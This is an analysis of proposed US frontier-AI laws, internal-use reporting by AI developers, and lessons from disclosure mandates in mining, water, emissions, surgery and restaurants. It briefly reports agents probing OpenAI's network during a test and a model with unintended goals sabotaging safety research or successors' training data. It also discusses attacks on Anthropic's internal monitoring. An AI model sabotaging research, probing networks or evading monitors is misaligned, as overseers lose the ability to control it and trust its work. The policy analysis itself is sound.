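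The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day. These orders would give officials a way to act on an alarming report, which SB 53 does not.

The bill would also bar the federal government, including the president, from restricting a model on the same ground by any other route. Under the bill, the government could not have used export controls to shut down Anthropic's models if its reason had been an imminent catastrophic risk.

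#### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The bill had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative record dated September, shows no action after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They cite Politico's account that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits covering AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but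 had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### A federal limit or a federal floor

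Trahan's most important change concerns preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. The June draft would have frozen state rules for three years. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove that provision. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that they included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent.

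The July bill narrowed the range of state laws affected but dropped the time limit. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the clause targets, although the word "new" is ambiguous and might seem to spare laws already in force.

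Trahan's November outline would instead set a federal minimum, so states could keep more protective laws but federal law would override weaker ones. The table shows how both approaches would affect several state measures. The new text is unpublished, so the last column is based on the assumption that the federal duties remain as they were in July.

| State measure | July bill | November outline |
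|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day incident notice | Displaced | Displaced, because the federal deadline is 72 hours |
| New York's 72-hour incident notice | Displaced | Probably displaced, because the federal definition of an incident is broader |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Displaced | Depends on whether it is stricter than the federal audit |
| California's whistleblower protections | Probably kept, because they fall outside the three areas | Kept |
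| California's proposed independent testing of models | Blocked | Allowed if stricter than federal verification |

The two approaches lead to similar results for existing state laws, because the July bill matches or exceeds most of what those laws require. They differ much more over what states could do next, such as adopting the proposals that California's agencies released in November.

#### The problem of gaps

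The July bill would prevent states from imposing reporting duties on any AI developer in the three areas, but its federal duties apply only above 10^26 training operations. A company that trained a dangerous biology model with 5 × 10^25 operations would not have to report to the federal government, and no state could require it to report.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for independent verifiers would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the states would lose their powers that day. The Under Secretary would have until late August to create a channel for federal incident reports, and published frameworks would not be due until March 2028. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one that could take on clients. The sponsors could prevent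 a gap between state and federal requirements by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began.

Oddly, the clause as worded would stop states from demanding information about catastrophic risk but would not clearly stop them from limiting that risk directly. A state might be able to ban a model but not to make its developer disclose the test results that would justify the ban. A court could still block such a ban if it conflicted with another part of the federal law.

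A floor would avoid much of this but create uncertainty about which laws are "more protective". Suppose a state required notice within 24 hours but only of incidents that injured someone. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its definition would be narrower. A court that compared only the deadlines might uphold the state's, while a court that compared the laws as a whole might strike the state law down. Congress could reduce the number of lawsuits by specifying who compares the laws and requiring them to do so duty by duty.

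#### The argument for stricter states

Supporters of state laws argue that Congress acts too slowly to be the only source of rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the June draft turned the minimum standards set by states into a "federal ceiling". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, would also reject a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill with its own minimum standards, separate from his AI Kill Switch Act.

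The short history of these laws somewhat supports the idea that states can test policies for Congress. The June federal draft adopted and expanded the audits that Illinois had added, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. If Congress had barred states from acting in 2025, it would have had fewer examples to copy.

Even some critics of preemption see a federal role. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, opposed a broad federal override but said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The frontier reporting laws address those risks, so his position could support a national reporting rule. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, proposed that Congress match the strongest protections in state law and leave courts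 to resolve any remaining direct conflicts.

### How much duplicate reporting costs

The industry's case for a single rule rests largely on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. More than 90 per cent of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about economic growth. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it does not measure what frontier developers spend on filing the same report several times.

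Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, argued at the December debate that conflicting rules burden small companies most. He cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do it. That conflict is real, but it comes from online safety law. The three frontier laws place few duties on small companies, and a developer can obey all of them at once.

OpenAI has proposed a federal framework, which would give companies like it one set of definitions to follow. But a single national rule can be lenient or strict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's release. Eight days later, Anthropic published a competing plan that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

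The three existing state laws are similar enough that duplicate reporting should add little work. They define a critical safety incident in identical terms, and a developer can publish one safety framework on its website for readers in every state. If a developer had four reportable incidents a year and spent five hours adapting each notice for each of the other two states, the extra work would come to 40 hours a year. Even ten times that would be a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue.

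The Illinois audit will cost far more, but only Illinois requires one, so the developer is not paying for the same work twice. Preemption would also save little on the audit, because the FRONTIER Act would require one every year too. Congress also could not remove the largest difference in format that developers face, between American reports and the EU's Model Report.

Costs could rise if officials in several states interpreted the same words differently. The dispute over OpenAI's framework shows that a company's lawyers can spend time on a single ambiguous sentence, which three attorneys general could each interpret differently. More states may also pass laws. Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California but added child protection plans for popular chatbots. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to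 Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and Fiefia plans to bring it back. A few states with such additions would create more work than the present three do.

Congress could prevent much of the duplication without limiting what states may require. The July bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to the federal government, and SB 53 lets California accept federal incident rules at least as strict as its own. A developer could file one federal notice, and states with stricter laws could ask for a supplement covering only what the notice left out.

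## Reports on how developers use their own models

Developers already use their own models extensively. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. California's quarterly summaries and the EU's Model Report both cover internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither regime specifies which facts a developer should disclose about it.

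### Why release documents miss internal use

A system card describes one model at about the time customers get access to it. By then the developer's staff may have relied on the model for some time, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development. The card also does not have to cover work unrelated to that model, such as testing other models or research that has not yet led to a product.

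A model that is already on sale can pose different risks when used inside the company that built it. A customer might use it to write a website, while the developer's staff might let it edit the software and data used to train the next model. Charnock and colleagues therefore define an internally deployed model as any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. Under that narrower definition, a developer could remove a model from its report by selling access to it, even if its staff kept using it as before.

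Charnock and colleagues favour a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. One possible trigger is any change that undermines the developer's safety case, its documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. A report after a large jump in capability would be thorough, while one after a quiet quarter could mostly confirm the previous report. The 90-day deadline is easier to enforce than the requirement to report significant changes early, because officials can tell when a report is late but cannot see from outside the company whether such a change has happened.

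### What changes when AI does the research

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence about AI's role in AI research and development (AI R&D). Its *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each release, in which Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

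In another experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing what to work on.

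Faster research could make safety rules outdated between reviews and spread faults from one model to the next. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model with unintended goals, or one compromised by an attacker, could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt its successors' training data. Human reviewers might catch these problems, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can work faster by reviewing less code, and outsiders would not know it had done so.

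Progress might also stall if models never learn to pick worthwhile problems or if computing power runs short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, but it has a commercial interest in the matter, and almost all the evidence comes from inside companies like it. Officials need regular data from several developers to reach their own view.

### What to ask, and who should see the answers

Charnock and colleagues group their proposed questions into four categories. They leave the exact division between public and private reporting to later work, so the decisions and recipients in this table are inferences from the benefits and harms they describe.

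| Category | Example question | Decision it could inform | Suitable recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far do internal models exceed public ones, for instance at hacking? | Whether to test a model before its release | Regulator at once, the public later |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | Which developer to inspect, and which part of its work | Regulator for details of each task, the public for review rates and a general list of uses |
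| Safety mitigations | How has the developer tried to defeat its own monitoring? | Whether to accept that internal use is safe enough | Auditor, with a general description for the public |
| Governance | Who may use the models, and what happens when one misbehaves? | Whether to require different procedures | The public for the rules, an auditor for evidence that staff follow them |

A developer would also report its models' scores on tests of AI research and software engineering, and how much of its internal computing goes to models doing privileged work. A sudden rise in either could warn a regulator that a much stronger model was coming, giving it time to prepare tests. A competitor could draw the same conclusion, and might learn of a new training run long before the release. The research and engineering tests will need replacing because the best models are approaching the maximum score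 on some of them, and each replacement will interrupt the comparison with earlier reports.

The usage questions cover which tasks the models do and how long they typically run without human steering: seconds, minutes, hours or days. If two developers use AI for coding but only one lets agents change training code for days at a time, an inspector should probably visit that one first. The answers could reveal a new way of working to rivals, or draw criticism to a company that reviews little of its models' work. Companies already publish general statements about their uses. OpenAI, for example, has said its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug training runs. Charnock and colleagues see little downside to disclosing how much a developer reviews and by what methods. They suggest that a fuller measure, which also tracks the defects reviewers find, may belong in private summaries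 to regulators.

Anthropic's monitoring figures show how hard it is for outsiders to interpret a safeguard. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every agent action on the platform before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That rate could mean the agents behaved well or the monitor missed a lot. A slower system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and refers about 50 of them to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The system therefore refers at most about one transcript in a million to a person, so its value depends almost entirely on how well the automated checks work.

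A regulator could judge those checks better if it knew whether anyone had tried to evade them. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Such results should go to an auditor first, because publishing an unfixed vulnerability would help a thief and could also help a misbehaving model that read the report.

Information about governance is the easiest category to publish. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour before giving it to staff widely, and a regulator could ask whether one day was enough. The regulator would also want to know who has the authority to stop a test, since OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after agents had probed the company's network. Disclosure mainly harms the company's reputation, which an auditor can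 protect by agreeing to keep its review confidential. Another drawback of publishing is that developers might cite a rival's weaker rules to defend their own.

A government that wanted a shorter list could begin with the four questions that Charnock and colleagues would put first:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
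- which safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

They chose these questions because the answers would be valuable and not too burdensome to provide. But only the last requires a number, so developers could answer the others in general prose, as many companies did on the G7 questionnaire.

### Why the companies' own figures cannot be ranked

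Reports that give numbers are not necessarily comparable either. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a measure of how much of their work AI does. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and he has given higher figures since. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern".

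| Company and figure | What it counts | Out of what | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, more than 25% (October 2024) | Code that AI generated | All new code at Google | Engineers review and accept it |
| Anthropic, more than 80% (May 2026) | Code that Claude wrote | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | Engineers direct and review |
| Anthropic, 26% (August 2026) | Work in which Claude does most of a task from a general instruction | The AI R&D work that Anthropic measured | People supervise |
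| OpenAI, goal reached (September 2026) | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days | Nothing, because it is not a share | People direct the work and set priorities |

Google's 2024 figure and Anthropic's 26 per cent are almost the same, but they don't show which company has automated more of its research. Google's figure covers code for search, maps and phones, most of which has little to do with building AI. Anthropic's covers only AI R&D, but it includes tasks besides coding and requires AI to contribute more before work is counted. The figures are also nearly two years apart.

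Anthropic's own figures vary just as widely. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code. It led 26 per cent of AI R&D, and led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic could appear to have automated a quarter of its work or nearly all of it, depending on which figure it chose to publish. The Decoder's headline gives a different figure for code, more than 90 per cent.

Counting code also measures volume rather than productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, which Anthropic also thinks is too high.

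The 26 per cent figure has a different weakness, which is that it depends on subjective classification. Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI collaborates under close human direction, and at AL4 it leads while a human supervises. Anthropic placed its work on the scale by examining Slack messages and other internal records. The line between close direction and supervision is unclear, so two careful raters could disagree about many tasks. If a company had measured 1,000 tasks, reclassifying 100 of them from AL4 to AL3 would lower its result from 26 to 16 per cent without any change in how it worked. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

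OpenAI's milestone leaves out how often the system works without help. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A rival whose system completed the same tasks half as often might also announce that it had built a research intern.

### Definitions that would allow a comparison

To compare developers, a regulator would have to specify what each measure counts, what it divides by, what period it covers and how it treats human review. The draft below uses records that a developer's software can keep automatically.

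| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Human review to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes | Changes in which AI wrote at least 90% of the final lines | All changes merged into code that trains, tests or monitors frontier models | Share that a qualified person read in full before merging |
| AI-led experiments | Computing used by experiments that an agent designed and started without a person approving that experiment | All computing used for AI R&D, including failed experiments | Share whose results a person checked before anyone acted on them |
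| Long unsupervised runs | Agent-hours in runs that continued for over eight hours without human input | All agent-hours on privileged tasks | Share of the runs that a person examined afterwards |

Each measure would cover a full calendar quarter. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its computing for AI R&D went to safety work comes from a single week in July 2026, and a company free to choose its own week could pick a flattering one. The 90 per cent and eight-hour limits are arbitrary, though they would be the same for every company, and a regulator should test them on real records before putting them in a rule.

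Suppose that Developer A merges 10,000 changes to its training code in a quarter. AI writes 8,000 of them, and people read 7,200 of those before merging. Developer B merges 4,000 changes, of which AI writes 2,400, and people read 1,200 of those. B is the better place for a regulator to start an inspection, because it merges 1,200 AI-written changes that no person has read, or 30 per cent of its total, compared with 800, or 8 per cent, at A. A regulator that looked only at AI's share of the work would worry more about A, where AI writes 80 per cent of the changes, than about B, where it writes 60 per cent.

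This method has limits. Changes range from one line to thousands, so a developer should also report the number of lines. Laboratories also organise research differently, and one that runs a few very large experiments will report different figures from one that runs thousands of small ones, even if both give AI the same freedom. Inspectors can use the figures to decide where to look, but a difference of a few percentage points between companies would mean very little.

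### Quarterly filings and notice within four days

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that opposed copying SB 53 nationally, has proposed a federal system that relies on measures of this kind (DiMolfetta, 2026). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would require companies to send the government a confidential report on the automation of their AI R&D every quarter, and to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The requirement would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

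ARI borrowed this design from US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and prompt notices of important events. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 rule that applies the same four-day period to material cyber incidents.

The quarterly reports would centre on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours AI had replaced, could only supplement these figures. Companies would also report the share of autonomous outputs that a person had examined and apply a common test of whether human oversight was meaningful. The criteria are whether people can and do intervene before other work incorporates an output, whether outputs arrive slowly enough for people to assess each one, whether people have the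 information to verify safety, and whether the review procedure gives them real control.

This test improves on a review rate alone. If ten people had to read A's 7,200 changes in a quarter with 60 working days, each would read 12 a day. That might be easy if the changes were short but impossible if each ran to thousands of lines, and the test would require the company to account for their length.

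Charnock and colleagues propose nearly the same timetable, but many of their questions require descriptive answers. ARI's plan is better suited to comparing companies, while theirs would provide more information about why a company's figures had changed. A regulator could combine the two plans by asking for a short explanation whenever a figure changed by more than a set amount.

ARI would leave measurement rules to regulators, who would also have to define "material change" precisely. Automation often grows gradually, so there may be no particular day on which it becomes material. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, or about four percentage points a month if the increase was steady. At that rate, a rule requiring notice after every five-point rise would have produced a notice about every five weeks. A ten-point rule would have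 produced one about every ten weeks, only slightly more often than the quarterly report. The four-day notice might work better for discrete events, such as the first time a company lets agents merge changes to training code without human approval.

Officials would also need a way to check the figures. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That works only if someone outside the company has access to it. In 2026 METR published the first study of these risks to cover several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their strongest internal models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give resident evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own employees'. ARI would go further by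 letting the government examine a developer's internal records, or send an accredited verifier to do so, when a filing raised concerns. It would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but not truthful disclosures or errors corrected in good faith.

Other proposals are less specific. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has until about 1 February 2027 to make its recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, its head, Jay Clayton, has called incident reporting a central priority. Incident reports would not cover ordinary internal use, however. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes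 three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would help evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. Quarterly filings could help such a regulator decide which models to examine first.

### Trade secrets, security, racing and targets

Developers have good reason to protect some of this information. The usual ways to do so are delaying publication, publishing only aggregate figures, and filing reports confidentially. Each addresses only some of the objections to disclosure.

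A rule could protect trade secrets by delaying publication of details such as internal computing use until the model's release, or for a year if the company never released it. Otherwise, if internal computing jumped in January because of a model due for release in June, publishing the January figure in April might reveal the model. Combining companies' figures protects secrets less reliably when there are so few developers. If the government published an average for three companies and one of them had already published its own figure, each of the other two could calculate the other's exactly. Ranges would be safer than averages in the yearly industry-wide report that ARI would publish.

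Security information needs stronger protection. A weakness in a monitoring system stays dangerous until someone fixes it, so a fixed delay before publication does not help. Confidential filing keeps the weakness from the public but would put the details of several developers' defences in one government office, making it a target for foreign spies. Developers could instead file counts and dates, such as how many weaknesses an outside tester found and when the developer fixed the last one, and keep the technical details on their own premises for examiners to read.

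Charnock and colleagues also discuss the risk that a company could speed up its own automation after learning that a rival had moved more computing into internal research, though they consider this risk minimal. Even old or combined figures might provoke that response, because a company could assume that its rivals had advanced further since. Confidential filing is therefore the best protection. But companies already announce their progress when it suits them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September 2026. Keeping official reports secret would not stop those announcements, and it would leave the public dependent on them. ARI's compromise is to require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, where rivals have least to gain.

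None of these protections stops companies from improving their reported figures without reducing the risk. If officials treat a high review rate as a sign of safety, a company can raise it by having staff approve changes without reading them. If they worry about autonomous work, a company can have someone click "continue" every few hours. Confidentiality might make this easier, because fewer people would see the figures. Companies could also have incentives to exaggerate automation to investors and play it down to regulators, so officials should compare the filings with the companies' public statements.

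The best check would be to test how well the reviewers catch faults. With the developer's agreement, an examiner could insert 100 harmless but detectable faults into proposed changes in a copy of the training code, then count how many the reviewers found. A company that reported reading 90 per cent of changes but found 20 of the faults would have a weaker safeguard than one that read half of the changes and found 45.

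## What mandatory disclosure changed in other industries

No reporting law for frontier AI has been in force long enough to show whether it changes what developers do. Economists have, however, studied how older disclosure laws affected mines, water utilities, factories, hospitals and restaurants.

The best of these studies compare organisations that had to disclose with similar ones that did not, before and after the law took effect. Suppose violations fall from 10 a year to 7 at companies the law covers, and from 10 to 9 at companies it doesn't. Researchers would credit the law with a fall of two, because violations at the covered companies would probably have fallen by one anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law.

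### Mine safety records that were already public

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. Companies that own American mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must now include their mines' safety records in those reports. They must also file a notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger. ARI has proposed the same deadline for reporting changes in automated AI research.

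The federal mine inspectorate had been publishing the same records on its website since 2000, but outsiders found them hard to use. An investor, for example, would have had to trace a chain of subsidiaries to learn that Berkshire Hathaway partly owned the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to make the new disclosures with about 23,500 whose owners did not, using data from 2002 to 2013. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent in the first group relative to the second. Serious injuries, meaning those that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week, fell by 13 per cent. At a typical mine with 100 full-time workers, that is about one fewer serious injury every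 five years.

Minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, fell as well, so inspectors were probably not just downgrading serious violations to spare companies the financial consequences of a serious citation. Coal mines covered by the law also produced 7.1 per cent less per hour of work than they otherwise would have, which raised labour costs by roughly 0.9 per cent of revenue.

Investors noticed the new reports. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent in the two days after an imminent danger notice, and by about 2 per cent after a company's first such notice. Before the law, when these notices appeared only on the inspectorate's website, prices barely moved. Christensen and colleagues could not determine how much of the safety improvement came from concern about share prices and how much from managers' concern for their reputations. The law also made senior executives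 sign off on their companies' safety records every quarter, which may have drawn their attention to problems they had been able to overlook.

The study's main weakness is that a disaster prompted the law, and disasters can make mines safer by themselves. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 per cent in the second year after a disaster. This would distort the comparison only if companies that file with the SEC reacted more strongly than private ones. Christensen and colleagues checked how both groups had responded to an earlier mining disaster and the 2006 safety law for all mines that followed it, and found no difference. That makes the result fairly credible, although the two groups may have reacted differently in 2010.

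### Drinking water and carbon emissions

Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to give customers an annual report listing any violations of drinking water standards. The reports seem to have reduced violations even though households usually can't switch to another supplier. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, these utilities' severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent.

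These are large effects, but they come from a single state and depend on comparing large utilities with small ones. Large utilities have more staff and money, so they might have improved faster anyway. Utilities also take many of the water samples themselves, which gives them some room to influence how many violations are recorded.

A later study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), addressed the first of these problems. It used national data from 1990 to 2001 and again found that disclosure reduced violations, though the results were less robust for some methods of disclosure than for the basic requirement to report.

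It is unclear whether pressure from customers caused the improvement. Baker and colleagues found no sign that utilities' responses depended on their customers' politics or demographics. Such a pattern might have appeared if the best-organised communities were applying the pressure. Managers may simply have wanted to avoid sending every household a letter about contaminated water. Utilities don't appear to have neglected other standards to improve the figures customers would notice most.

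Since 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a stock exchange have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to a control group of other European companies.

The size of this effect is uncertain. A 2020 version of Downar and colleagues' paper put it at 14 to 18 per cent, and Jouvenot and Krueger's *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (2019) estimated about 16 per cent for the same law. All three estimates are in the same direction, but the largest is more than double the smallest. Each would also be wrong if some other change in Britain around 2013 had affected British companies but not the comparison group.

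Jouvenot and Krueger attribute the cuts to pressure from large investors, competitors and other interested groups. After companies reported, share prices rose for those with low emissions for their industry and fell for those with high emissions. Investors could make that comparison because the law required standardised reporting. This is some of the best evidence that shared definitions make reports more useful, although neither study compared a standardised rule with a looser one.

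### Did toxic emissions really fall?

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, makes American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. By 2010 it covered about 650 chemicals and almost 21,000 facilities. Total reported releases had fallen by 30 per cent since 2001, according to SEJ's *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*.

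Researchers cannot use that fall to measure the inventory's effect, because other environmental rules, new technology and factory closures also reduced emissions. Factories in the same industries started reporting at the same time, and there were no comparable figures from before, so researchers lack a good comparison group and a baseline.

There is also a dispute about whether the reported reductions were real. Factories do not have to measure their releases. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* explains that they may use theoretical calculations or engineering estimates, or subtract the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought. A change of method could therefore lower a factory's reported releases even if its actual releases stayed the same.

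Monitors run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not always show reductions as large as factories reported. Reports on lead and nitric acid also failed a statistical test of their first digits. In many sets of real measurements, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. Invented or carelessly estimated figures often don't follow this pattern. The test can show that a set of figures is suspicious, but not which factories got theirs wrong or whether they did so deliberately.

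Other evidence is more favourable. When Minnesota officials searched for companies that had failed to report, they found many, but these were mostly small polluters and hardly affected the total. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) also used the first-digit test and found that lead reports had become more accurate over time. Some of the fall in emissions was probably real, but the reports alone cannot show how much.

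Journalists used the inventory to investigate polluters, but the national totals do not show whether journalists, neighbours, investors or regulators persuaded any particular factory to change. Frontier developers also produce most of their own test results, so a run of improving safety scores could raise the same doubts.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how many patients died after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined the effects using national data on elderly patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The study included everyone at risk of needing surgery, not only those who had it, so it also covered patients whom surgeons turned away.

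Hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover, according to a University of Bristol summary of Dranove and colleagues. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that, overall, the cards increased the use of medical resources and worsened patients' health, especially among the sickest. The researchers limit this conclusion to the short run, and their data cover only one group of patients.

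A surgeon's record can improve while patients do worse. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1 per cent risk of dying and 20 with a 10 per cent risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 patients die. If the surgeon stops accepting the 20 sicker patients, the published death rate falls from 2.8 to 1 per cent. But if those patients have a 15 per cent risk of dying without surgery, on average three of them die instead of two. Report cards can adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon may still notice risks that the adjustment misses.

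Surgeons and hospitals changed their behaviour, apparently because they expected patients and other doctors to judge them by the results. Healthcare Economist's review of several studies, *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), suggests that providers improve quality and avoid sick patients mainly when report cards are public. Keeping the report cards confidential might therefore reduce the incentives both to cheat and to improve.

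An AI developer could make its results look better in a similar way, by leaving out its hardest tests or stopping a test that was going badly. A regulator could make this harder by having developers file a list of planned tests in advance and account for any they did not finish. The EU's Code of Practice fixes the main categories of risk but leaves much of the choice of tests to signatories.

### The restaurant grades that seemed to prevent food poisoning

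In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display to customers. Five years later, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent relative to the rest of California. Their estimate became one of the most influential findings in favour of disclosure. Nearly 30 places worldwide have since introduced restaurant grades.

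Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the evidence using hospital data covering a much longer period and newly collected records of illnesses. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before grading began. As the outbreak faded, illness fell throughout the region. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella cases fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles County and by about 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

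Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found almost the same benefit, even though none of the counties had begun grading. When they corrected the model and used these counties as the comparison group for Los Angeles, the effect of the grades disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that hospital admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. The southern counties seem the better comparison because they shared the outbreak. Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence that the Los Angeles grades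 had also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which would have made the comparison a poor one.

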